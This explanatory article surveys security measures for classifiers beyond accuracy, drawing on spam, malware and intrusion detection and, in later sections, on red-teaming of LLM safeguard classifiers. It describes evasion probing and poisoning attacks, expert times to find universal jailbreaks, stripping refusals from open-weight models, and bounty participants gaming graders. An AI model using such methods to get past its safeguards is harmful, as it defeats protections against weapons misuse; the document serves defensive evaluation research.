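# Measuring the security of classifiers beyond accuracy: attack delay, difficulty of reverse engineering, detectability and recoverability

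## How a deployed classifier is attacked, and where the four measures come from

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. In security work there are usually two, legitimate and malicious, and the input may be an email, a program file, a card payment or a question to a chatbot. The defender runs the classifier, and the attacker wants it to accept malicious inputs. Much of the early research on attacks against classifiers concerned spam filters, which are still the easiest case to follow.

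The designer of a spam filter starts from a store of past emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. Software turns each email into features, which are measurable properties such as whether a given word occurs in it. A learning algorithm then looks for a rule that reproduces the labels from the features. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the usual form of this search as choosing the rule f that minimises

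Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

where x stands for the features of an email, y for its label and ℓ for the penalty on a wrong answer. The term ρ penalises complicated rules, so that the algorithm does not simply memorise its examples, and λ sets the balance between the two. To test the result, the designer runs the filter on labelled emails that played no part in the training.

Each test email has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a spam message that the filter catches, and a true negative is a legitimate message that it lets through. A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter sends to the junk folder. A false negative is spam that reaches the inbox, and causing one on purpose is called evasion. The standard scores are calculated from counts of these outcomes. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter sorts correctly, precision is the share of flagged messages that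 are spam, and recall is the share of spam that it flags.

Scores of this kind predict future performance only if future mail resembles the stored mail, which Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. In *Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 account of Facebook's defences against abuse, Stein, Chen and Mangla point out that in most learning problems the people who produce the data either gain from good learning or do not care. People who search the web, for example, want the ranking to work. Spammers want the filter to learn nothing, so they have a strong reason to break the stationarity assumption.

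### Attacks on the training data and attacks on the deployed model

An attacker can target a classifier during training or after it is built. Barreno and colleagues call interference with the training data a causative attack, and an attack that only exploits the finished classifier an exploratory attack. The current official terms, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), are poisoning for attacks at the training stage and evasion for attempts to get altered inputs past a deployed model.

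Barreno and colleagues give an example of poisoning a filter that looks only at which words a message contains. The sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" has the same words as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A spammer can first send the harmless version, wait for the filter to retrain on it as legitimate mail, and then start sending the pitch. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by poisoning only 1% of its training messages.

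The four measures describe attacks on the deployed model. Poisoning is relevant to them only when a defender repairs a filter by retraining it on recent mail, some of which attackers wrote.

### The attack-defence cycle

The attacker begins by submitting probes, which are inputs meant to reveal how the classifier responds. Probes travel by the same route as everybody else's traffic. For example, a spammer can open an account with the mail provider, send messages to it and see which folder they land in. *'Security Theater'* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018) simulates an attacker in roughly this position, who knows which features the classifier uses but not its type or training data, and learns only whether each probe passes.

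In the simpler of two attacks by Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, the attacker starts with a few inputs that the classifier accepts, such as legitimate emails from the attacker's own inbox, and probes the classifier with randomly altered versions. The attacker adds every version the classifier accepts to the collection and starts later probes from any input in it, making larger alterations as the share of accepted probes rises. After a set number of probes, the attacker begins exploitation, which consists of picking two accepted inputs, altering both slightly and submitting a random blend of them. The attacker repeats this many more times than there were probes. The more elaborate attack concentrates the probes near the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs and trains a substitute classifier on the responses. The researchers tested the attacks on ten datasets, three of them from cybersecurity.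 Classifiers that looked more than 90% accurate to their owners accepted over 95% of the attack inputs on average.

That last figure probably makes the attack look more effective than it is. The procedure counts an input as a success if the classifier accepts it, but doesn't check whether a blend of two acceptable emails would still sell anything. Barreno and colleagues note that disguising a spam message can make it less valuable, which limits how much a real spammer will disguise it.

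Once the campaign starts, the incoming data change. Any such change is called concept drift, and much of it is innocent, as when people start writing about newly popular products. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) distinguishes adversarial drift, which attackers cause by adapting to the deployed classifier. Only the malicious inputs change, and the change counts as adversarial drift only if it lowers the classifier's performance. The direction of the change depends on the classifier, because the attacker learned from its answers, so the classifier's designer has some influence over what later attacks will look like.

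The defender now has to notice the attack, which is hard because a false negative looks like legitimate email until somebody labels it, and labeling takes human time. Programs that watch the incoming data for statistical change need no labels, but they also flag changes that do the classifier no harm. Facebook could use reports from its users and its view of the whole network. In one phishing campaign that Stein and colleagues describe, the attacker used a small set of accounts to send links to a fake page that collected passwords, then used each newly stolen account to send more. Facebook's system detected the campaign in hour 8, after it had grown considerably. The campaign's volume then fell as Facebook returned the accounts to their owners.

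Repair usually means retraining the classifier on the newly collected attacks, adding features that distinguish them from legitimate inputs, or both. This can fail when an attacker has learned enough about the legitimate data to imitate it so closely that no rule built on the existing features separates the two. After such an attack, called data nullification, the defender has to find new features and gather new data.

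If the repair works, the attacker eventually notices that messages no longer arrive and starts probing again. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes several rounds of this cycle. Spammers first misspelled the words that gave them away and padded their messages with words typical of honest mail. In 2005 they began to put the text inside an attached image, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distorted lettering websites use to keep out bots, and defenders turned to classifiers that use the image's visual properties.

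Stein and colleagues divide each cycle of attack and defense into four phases. In Attack, the defender has not yet noticed the attack. In Detect, the defender has noticed it but is still building a response. In Defense, the response works and the attacker has not found out. In Mutate, the attacker looks for a way around it. The defender tries to shorten Attack and Detect and to lengthen Defense and Mutate. Some of Facebook's methods for doing this had little to do with better classification. For example, Facebook let a suspected phishing account see its own messages but hid them from the intended victims, so the attacker took longer to discover the response. Facebook also preferred features that are hard for an attacker to change, such as the sender's network address, over easily changed ones, such as a message's wording.

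The four measures attach to this cycle as follows.

| Part of the cycle | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the attacker's effort to the first attack that works | The attacker spends time, queries, labour or money | Attack delay |
| The exchange of probes and answers | The attacker builds up a picture of the decision rule, or a usable copy of it | Difficulty of reverse engineering |
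| From the first probe to the alarm | Hostile inputs mix with ordinary traffic | Detectability |
| From the alarm to a working classifier | The defender collects labels, retrains, or looks for new features | Recoverability |

Attack delay can in principle be measured in time, queries or money. Difficulty of reverse engineering also concerns effort and is easily confused with delay, but a spammer who stumbles on one wording that passes the filter has ended the delay while knowing almost nothing about how the filter works. The attacker's knowledge matters later, because a well-informed attacker can imitate legitimate mail more closely, which makes both detection and repair harder. Detectability covers the periods before and after the breach, because a burst of odd probes may reveal the attacker before any attack has worked. Recoverability concerns whether repair is possible at all and, if so,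 how long it takes and how much it costs.

### Proactive and reactive security

In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) distinguish proactive security, which comes before a breach, from reactive security, which comes after it. Proactive security is meant to increase δ_P, the time and effort an attacker needs to degrade the classifier. Reactive security is meant to reduce δ_R, the time the defender needs to detect and fix the damage. They compare the first to protecting a precious object with thicker vault walls and the second to protecting it with cameras and alarms. Of the four measures, δ_P corresponds to attack delay, which depends partly on the difficulty of reverse engineering, while δ_R includes both detection and repair time.

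In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) use "proactive" differently, to describe a way of working. A proactive designer simulates likely attacks before deployment and prepares countermeasures, while a reactive one waits for real attacks and studies them. The expected result is the same in both usages. Biggio and colleagues say simulation will slow each step of the race by forcing the attacker to spend more time, skill and resources, but they do not promise that it will end the race.

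*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) gives a mathematical reason to think that reacting to attacks can protect a system nearly as well as planning against them in advance. In its model, a defender spreads a fixed budget over the routes into a system, and money spent on a route raises the attacker's cost of using it. In each round the attacker takes a route and collects whatever is valuable along the way. Barth and colleagues judge a defence by the attacker's return, which is payoff divided by cost. They compare a planner who knows the whole system but must commit to one fixed allocation with a defender who starts out knowing nothing and gradually shifts budget towards the routes that attackers have used. For any ε above zero, the attacker's return against the learning defender is at most 1 + ε times the return against the best fixed plan,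 provided the game lasts long enough. The required number of rounds grows as 1/ε.

The theorem holds only if no single attack is catastrophic and the defender can move the budget without loss. A spam filter easily meets the first condition, since one more unwanted advertisement does little harm. A classifier that screens requests for help with building a weapon may well not meet it. In the model, the defender also sees every attack once it has happened, so the case for reactive security assumes what detectability is meant to measure. Sethi and colleagues cite the result in their 2018 paper without these conditions, but their own position does not depend on it. They want to combine the two approaches because design choices can make later detection and repair easier or harder.

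### The 2018 proposal

The four measures come from that same paper, by Tegjyot Singh Sethi, Mehmed Kantardzic, Lingyu Lyu and Jiashun Chen. In one sentence of a late section on where the field should go, they call attack delay, difficulty of reverse engineering, detectability and recoverability "more useful to dynamic security" than accuracy, precision and recall. The paper's experiments compare classifier designs but don't test whether a defender guided by the four measures fares better than one guided by accuracy.

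Stein and colleagues, engineers who ran a deployed system that made 25 billion checks a day, had already written in 2011 that "response and detection latencies can be more important than precision and recall". The idea also draws on two academic fields that had mostly worked separately. Researchers in adversarial machine learning studied how to make a classifier harder to evade, but paid little attention to what happens after it is evaded. Researchers working on data streams studied how quickly a model recovers from change, but treated the change as if nobody had caused it. In a companion article, *When Good Machine Learning Leads to Bad Security*, Kantardzic and Sethi (2018) argued for joining the two fields because most learning methods assume a static world, whereas security is an arms race.

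The original wording of the third item, "detect-ability of vulnerability of classifiers", is ambiguous. It could refer to how easily somebody finds a weakness in the model or how easily an attack is detected. The paper discusses detecting attacks elsewhere, and only that sense fits the cycle.

They also give formulas for only some of the measures they name. The effective attack rate is the share of attack inputs that the classifier wrongly accepts. Adversarial margin density is the share of those accepted inputs on which an ensemble, a group of models trained on the original data, is divided. They use it as a stand-in for both detectability and recoverability. A third formula, for what they call data leakage, counts the attack inputs that fall inside a tight boundary around the legitimate training data. They offer no way to measure attack delay or difficulty of reverse engineering beyond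 a toy example with yes-or-no features, so exact definitions of these two have to come from other work. Some of that work is much older than the proposal. Barreno and colleagues report that Lowd and Meek published an algorithm for reverse engineering a classifier in 2005.

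## Why accuracy, precision and recall do not measure security

Accuracy, precision and recall all come from counts of the four test outcomes: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

A related figure, the false positive rate, is FP / (FP + TN), the share of legitimate inputs that the classifier wrongly flags.

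### A worked example

Suppose a classifier with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate checks 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. Attackers then learn what it accepts and change their inputs, which reduces recall to 5%, while legitimate users behave as before.

| | Before the attackers adapt | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious events flagged (TP) | 99 | 5 |
| Malicious events accepted (FN) | 1 | 95 |
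| Legitimate events flagged (FP) | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Legitimate events accepted (TN) | 989,901 | 989,901 |
| Accuracy | 99.00% | 98.99% |
| Precision | 0.98% | 0.05% |
| Recall | 99% | 5% |

Accuracy falls by only about 0.01 percentage points when the number of successful attacks rises from 1 to 95, because every event counts equally towards accuracy and 9,999 in every 10,000 events are legitimate. A program that accepted every event would have an accuracy of 99.99%, which is higher than this classifier ever achieves.

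Precision falls to about a twentieth of its earlier value, but the defender would have to investigate the alarms to notice, and their number has barely changed, from 10,098 to 10,004. Recall reflects the full collapse, but calculating it requires a count of the malicious events the classifier accepted, which nobody has for live traffic. The 95 successful attacks are mixed in with 989,901 legitimate events that the classifier also accepted.

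### Rare attacks

The low precision in the first column has nothing to do with clever attackers. It follows from the rarity of attacks. If π is the share of events that are malicious, then

Precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

When π is very small, false alarms outnumber true ones unless the false positive rate is also very small. People who judge a test by its accuracy tend to forget this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works out the consequences for software that looks for break-ins to computer systems. Its example is a site with a few tens of workstations that produces 1,000,000 log records and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate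 of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them.

More than two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that the warning still applied and the field still had no clear idea of what a low false alarm rate entails. Some common ways of presenting results, such as the ROC curve, make the problem harder to see. A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the classifier's threshold varies, and neither quantity depends on π. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, constructed a dataset with a class ratio of 1 to 100 on which the ROC curve looks excellent although precision is too low for many security uses. They also examined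 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common methodological errors in every one.

The rarity of attacks is a problem, but the standard measures can account for it. The designer can report precision at a realistic share of attacks and work to reduce false alarms. The problem would be just as bad if no attacker knew the classifier existed.

### Ageing data

A classifier can also get worse as the data it classifies change over time. In malware research, the usual test procedure, ten-fold cross-validation, hides this. The researcher divides the data at random into ten parts and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. Because the division ignores dates, the training data include programs newer than some of the test programs. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so the training data often include a relative of the program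 the classifier is supposed to detect.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this flatters the results. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and tested classifiers from earlier research. Their score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifiers Drebin and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83 under cross-validation. Their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32 when they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following two years.

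TESSERACT sets three rules for a fair test. Every training app must be older than every test app. The legitimate and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same period, since otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test data must match its share in reality. Breaking this last rule can change the result greatly. A version of MaMaDroid trained mostly on malware scored 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were.

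To summarise decline over time in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time, or AUT. If f(x_k) is the classifier's score in test period k, and there are N periods, then

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x_{k+1}) + f(x_k)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Area under time (AUT) is the average height of the line that joins a classifier's scores for successive periods, so a classifier with a perfect score throughout has an AUT of 1. Over 24 monthly periods, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep learning classifier that used Drebin's features.

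The last result suggested that deep learning might degrade more slowly. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), a larger study by an overlapping team, did not support this. On 259,230 apps from five years, Drebin and its deep learning counterpart scored 0.85 and 0.84 in cross-validation, but their AUT over 48 months was only 0.50 and 0.49. Deep learning was ahead in the second year of testing and behind in the third. By the end, both had fallen far below their 48-month averages. Drebin's AUT fell from 0.75 over the first three months to 0.14 over the last three.

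AUT is a better guide to future performance than a cross-validation score, but it still does not measure security. Some of the people who wrote the malware in these archives were probably trying to evade commercial antivirus products, but they are much less likely to have probed Drebin or MaMaDroid, which were research classifiers. Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate attacks on a classifier as an artificially induced worst case of concept drift. A classifier whose performance declines slowly over two years of archived apps could therefore still fail within a day against someone who studies it.

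### The argument from adaptation

Using realistic proportions and correct dates in the test data does not solve the problem of adaptive attackers. A test score estimates performance under the stationarity assumption, which is that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. Biggio and colleagues point out that cross-validation relies on this assumption because it resamples data the designer has already collected.

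If attackers choose their inputs after seeing the classifier's answers, the malicious inputs that arrive after deployment depend on the classifier, so no dataset collected beforehand can contain them.

Recall is an average over the test set. Suppose that a spam filter catches 9,900 of the 10,000 spam messages in a test, a recall of 99%. A spammer who discovers one of the 100 it missed, or something similar, can send a million copies, and the filter's recall on that campaign will be close to zero. Even when the test is sound, its score therefore sets no lower limit on performance under attack.

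The argument does not prove that any particular filter will fail. The spammer still has to find a message that gets past the filter and sells something, and the search may cost very little or more than the spammer can afford. A classifier is secure in practice if every input it accepts is either useless to the attacker or costs more to find than it earns. Whether a given classifier meets this condition is an empirical question that testing on past data cannot settle.

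Accuracy, precision and recall are still worth measuring. A spam filter that rejects all mail is impossible to evade, and only its false positives show that it is unusable. False positives affect honest users, who do not usually adapt to the filter, so a test on past data predicts these errors reasonably well.

### The "Security Theater" experiment

The *'Security Theater'* experiment by Sethi and colleagues measured how large the gap between accuracy and security can be. The simpler of its two attacks, Anchor Points, builds on inputs that the classifier has already accepted.

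The researchers scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and gave the attacker 1,000 probes. On probe i, the typical size of the random alteration is

R_i = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × (probes accepted so far / i)

with R_min set to 0.1 and R_max to 0.5. The exploitation phase submits blends of the form λa + (1 − λ)b, where a and b are slightly altered accepted inputs and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The researchers generated 2,000 such inputs per run and averaged the results over 30 runs.

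They measured success by the effective attack rate, the share of these attack inputs that the classifier accepts.

In the main experiment, the defender used a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates the two classes with a straight boundary. The table below shows the results for the three cybersecurity datasets. The last column is for the more elaborate attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute classifier.

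| Dataset | Accuracy before the attack | Share of Anchor Points probes accepted | Effective attack rate, Anchor Points | Effective attack rate, substitute classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (email spam) | 91% | 50% | 93% | 71% |
| KDD99 (network intrusion) | 99% | 91% | 99% | 93% |
| CAPTCHA (telling people from bots) | 100% | 92% | 99% | 97% |

Across all ten datasets, the average effective attack rate was 97.7% for Anchor Points and 91.2% for the other attack. The paper's headline claim of accuracy above 90% alongside evasion above 95% is somewhat loose, because only five of the ten classifiers were more than 90% accurate and only Anchor Points averaged above 95%. On those five classifiers, Anchor Points averaged about 97%, so the claim holds for that attack. Accuracy also didn't predict which classifiers would resist attack. The least accurate classifier, at 72%, accepted 97%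 of the Anchor Points inputs, and the most accurate, at 100%, accepted 99%.

A more serious problem is that the effective attack rate counts every accepted input as a success, even though the procedure never starts from a malicious input that needs disguising. A slightly altered blend of two legitimate emails may effectively be another legitimate email, and a filter that accepts it has arguably made no mistake. The problem is worse in the seven datasets that do not come from security, where "malicious" only means the class with label 1. On two of these, the classifier accepted 99% of the probes, which suggests that the attacker had little to discover.

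The experiment shows that large regions of the input space are vulnerable to an attacker with 1,000 probes, and that accuracy does not reflect this vulnerability. This does not necessarily mean that 97.7% of real attacks would work.

The attack's success also depended on the type of classifier. On the spam dataset, Anchor Points had an effective attack rate of 99% against a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but only 8% against a single decision tree. Sethi and colleagues left the low rates on decision trees for further investigation. Single trees were much more vulnerable on other datasets, and the average effective attack rate against them across all ten datasets was 83%.

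### Measuring recall on attacked data

Effective attack rate is one minus recall, calculated on attack inputs. A defender of the standard measures can therefore reasonably argue that if the problem is a lack of adaptive attacks in the test data, the designer can add some and recalculate recall without changing the formulas.

The security evaluation of Biggio, Fumera and Roli systematically measures how a classifier performs under attack. The designer specifies what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and which features the attacker can change. The designer then works out the best attack under these assumptions, applies it to the test data and scores the classifier. Repeating this for increasingly strong attacks produces a security evaluation curve, which plots performance against attack strength. The point at strength zero is the ordinary test score.

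In their spam example, Biggio and colleagues compared eight filters. Four used a linear support vector machine and four used logistic regression, another linear method, with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. They trained the filters on 10,000 emails from a public collection and tested them on the next 10,000 in order of date. Each filter gives a message the score

g(x) = w_0 + Σ w_i x_i

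where x_i is 1 if word i occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, and w_i is the weight of that word. In the basic setting a negative score means legitimate. The simulated spammer knows all the weights and may change up to n_max words in each message. The best strategy is then easy to find. The spammer goes through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring signs, misspells those that count towards spam and inserts those that count against it, until the allowance runs out. Unlike Anchor Points, this attack starts from real spam.

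The researchers scored the filters by the area under the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is at most 10%, because losing legitimate mail is much worse than receiving some spam. With no words changed, all eight filters performed about equally well, so a designer looking only at the usual scores could have picked any of them. As n_max rose, their scores diverged, and logistic regression with 20,000 words did clearly better than the rest at every attack strength. But every filter's score reached zero between 30 and 50 changed words, at which point all the test spam got through.

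The same method can expose a mistaken belief about a design. Biggio and colleagues simulated an identity check that combines a face and a fingerprint, and found that faking one can be enough to beat it, though many designers had assumed an impostor would need to fake both. At a setting that accepted 0.1% of impostors in ordinary testing, the system accepted 10% of those with a perfect copy of the right face and about 70% of those with a perfect copy of the right fingerprint. They acknowledge that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.

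Designers can also limit a simulated attack to changes that keep the malicious sample working. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) tested classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting the keywords in a file's internal structure. Removing an embedded object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is fairly easy, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords. With the false positive rate fixed at 0.5%, a linear support vector machine almost always accepted the malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who did not know the classifier and trained a substitute on 100 files did only slightly worse.

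These curves fix many of the problems with an ordinary test. They show how recall changes with what an attacker does, and they can affect the choice between designs that otherwise look equally good. They also restore a kind of guarantee, because if the simulated attacker knows everything about the classifier and attacks in the best possible way, real attackers working under the same limits can do no better. But the guarantee covers only the attack that the designer thought of, so the spam curves would not have helped against the switch to image spam.

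The curves also contain no information about time. Forty changed words measures how much the message was altered, and the simulation gives the spammer the classifier's weights. A real spammer might need an afternoon or a year to learn which words to change, and the curve would be the same. Converting attack strength into effort per successful attack requires a separate measurement.

The curve also doesn't show how visible an attack is. Suppose one spammer pastes forty innocent words in a block at the end of a message, and another works the same forty into its sentences. A filter of this kind gives both messages the same score because they contain the same words, so they occupy the same point on the curve. But recipients may well report the first as spam within minutes and take much longer to report the second.

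Finally, each curve describes a classifier that does not change. Biggio and colleagues say that they aim to find threats to counter before deployment, and that assessing how quickly a classifier recovers after the data change is a different goal. Two spam filters could have identical curves, both failing once a spammer changes forty words, even if retraining on the new spam restores one by the next morning while the other's features can no longer separate spam from legitimate mail.

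## Attack delay: what an attacker must spend before an attack works

Biggio and colleagues gave their simulated spammer the filters' weights. Attack delay measures the time, labour, queries, computation or money that a real attacker, who isn't given them, must spend between starting work on a classifier and the first attack that works.

The idea is older than machine learning. Security engineers have long rated systems by their work factor, the computing effort needed to break them, assuming the attacker already knows the design. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that language models need a similar measure, and that a model can be imperfect as long as breaking it takes more resources than realistic attackers are willing to spend.

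Any figure for attack delay depends on what counts as a working attack. A spam message works if it reaches the inbox and still sells something. For safeguard classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs or outputs for dangerous content, testers mostly look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer most or all requests in a forbidden domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a novice trying to make a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a trick that works once or twice is of little use.

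### The units of delay

Suppose a spammer spends an hour writing a program that sends one probe a minute from each of ten accounts, and the first useful message gets through after 6,000 probes. The delay is 6,000 queries, one hour of labour and about eleven hours of elapsed time. The computation is negligible, and the only money spent is on the accounts. If the mail provider halves the rate at which an account may send, the elapsed time nearly doubles and everything else stays the same.

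Each unit therefore serves a different purpose. Elapsed time is how long the defender has to prepare. Expert hours indicate how many people could carry out the attack, since few have the skill. Queries matter when the defender limits them or when each one risks setting off an alarm. Computation matters most for attacks that search automatically through many candidates. The other units can be converted to money and added together, but only at stated prices, which change over time.

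### Expected cost

Let c be the cost of one attempt and p the chance that it succeeds. The attacker pays c for the first attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the attacker is back at the start. The expected total cost E therefore satisfies

E = c + (1 − p)E

which gives

E = c / p

If an attempt costs $5 and succeeds 2% of the time, the first success costs $250 on average.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so each has the same chance of success whatever happened before. Real attackers learn from failures, which makes their later attempts better. But they also try slight variations on one idea, and if the idea is bad, all the variations fail.

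Even when the assumption holds, attackers' costs vary widely around the average. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the $250 example, nearly one in ten attackers succeeds within five attempts, for $25 or less, and half succeed within 35, for $175 or less, but one in twenty needs more than 148.

Suppose that 100 spammers each give up after spending $25. About ten will get through, and the group will still have spent an average of $250 per success. That average is useful to the operator of a spam filter, who cares about the total amount of spam and what it costs to send. A defender who can't tolerate a single breach instead needs the chance that at least one attacker succeeds within a given budget, which depends on the number of attackers as well as on p.

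### What a failed search proves

Testers often fail to find any attack that works. Suppose that they make 300 attempts at $5 each and all of them fail. The success probability could still be above zero, because the testers may have been unlucky. To find the largest value that is reasonably compatible with the result, set the chance of 300 straight failures to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 0.01, so with 95% confidence, the success probability is at most about 1% and the expected cost of a success is at least about $5 / 0.01 = $500.

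The testers spent $1,500 to establish a bound of $500, and the ratio is always about three to one. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, n failures give an upper bound on p of about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. The lower bound on expected cost is then about cn/3, a third of what the testers spent. A defender who wants to show that an attack costs at least $30,000 on average must spend about $90,000 on failed attacks.

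The bound, like a security evaluation curve, covers only the kind of attack the testers tried. It is also a bound on the average, so even if the average is $500, one attacker in a hundred would succeed at the first attempt.

### Timing an expert

The most direct way to measure attack delay is to time a skilled person breaking the system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives times for two leading AI systems released six months apart, tested on forbidden requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

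The two times measure somewhat different work. The attack on the first system was already public, so the 10 minutes covered finding and applying it. For the second system, the expert had to invent a new attack. Part of the 40-fold rise probably came from public attacks no longer working, which is real progress, but it doesn't mean that inventing an attack had become 40 times harder. The comparison also rests on only two systems.

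Delay varied almost as much within a single system. For one model, the institute's experts took five hours to develop a universal jailbreak for biological requests and 10 minutes to develop one for requests in another domain. Attacking a model with openly published weights took 20 minutes, because anyone who has the weights can remove the trained refusals and switch off additional classifiers. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across models from six providers, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute attributes differences in robustness mainly to how much effort a developer puts into its safeguards.

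The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so its times are actual delays, not lower bounds. But these are times for experts, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. It also cautions that a model's compliance doesn't show that its answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

### Thousands of hours of red-teaming

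Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had many people attack its Constitutional Classifiers at once. These safeguards are trained on artificial examples, which a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier reads the user's input, and another checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it midway.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack (or "red-team") a prototype, and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants had to find one method that would get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The reward for a full solution was up to $15,000. None of the 113 submitted reports contained a method that worked on all ten questions.

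The researchers estimated the effort by dividing time into short intervals and counting those in which each participant used the system. They calibrated the totals against the hours participants reported. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the self-reports may have inflated this estimate.

Adding up hours across attackers ignores what each one learns over time. The rule of three puts the expected delay at about 1,570 hours or more, but only if every hour has the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants averaged about 26 hours each. If a universal jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of accumulated insight, 183 people who each stop after 26 hours won't find it, however many hours they work in total.

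The incentives and rules also affected the result. Participants could describe a partial success, learn which of their answers had passed and try once more, which is more help than a real attacker would get. But they had no reason to go beyond half the detail, since that earned the full payment. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected points.

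The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but they tested it on a fixed set of attacks, not with thousands of hours of human effort. The 4,720-hour figure therefore applies only to the prototype. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty programme for the first generation of classifiers produced one universal jailbreak.

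Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared the earlier design with three successors. The first, an exchange classifier, reads each answer together with the question that prompted it. The second saves money by having a cheap classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. The third, used in production, replaces the cheap classifier with an even cheaper check on the language model's internal activity.

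The researchers counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts per vulnerability | Reported time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 27 hours on average for four universal jailbreaks |
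| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 100 hours for one universal jailbreak |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 33 hours on average |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 30 hours |

The production version took almost four times as many attempts per vulnerability as the earlier design, but testers found only one vulnerability in it. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if attempts were independent, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is plausible, especially since the production version closes a known gap, but these counts don't establish its size. The programme's questions and payments also changed between systems.

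The average time per discovery can be far from the time one attacker spends. In the last row, the red-teamers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability, but the person who found it spent only 30 of those hours.

Measured delay also depends on the attackers' skill and equipment. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some for the same classifier, with substantial effort and automated tools.

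A successful attack may also be less useful than it seems. When the same team tested two attacks on the earlier design using a set of hard science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker who needs correct answers might have to keep searching after finding an attack that gets past the classifier. But this protection may be temporary, because more recent research found that the loss of accuracy shrinks as models improve.

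### Dollars to a universal jailbreak

Human testing is slow, expensive and hard to replicate on another company's model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI automated most of it in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, largely from public sources. These techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks, of which a program drew 1,000 at random and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

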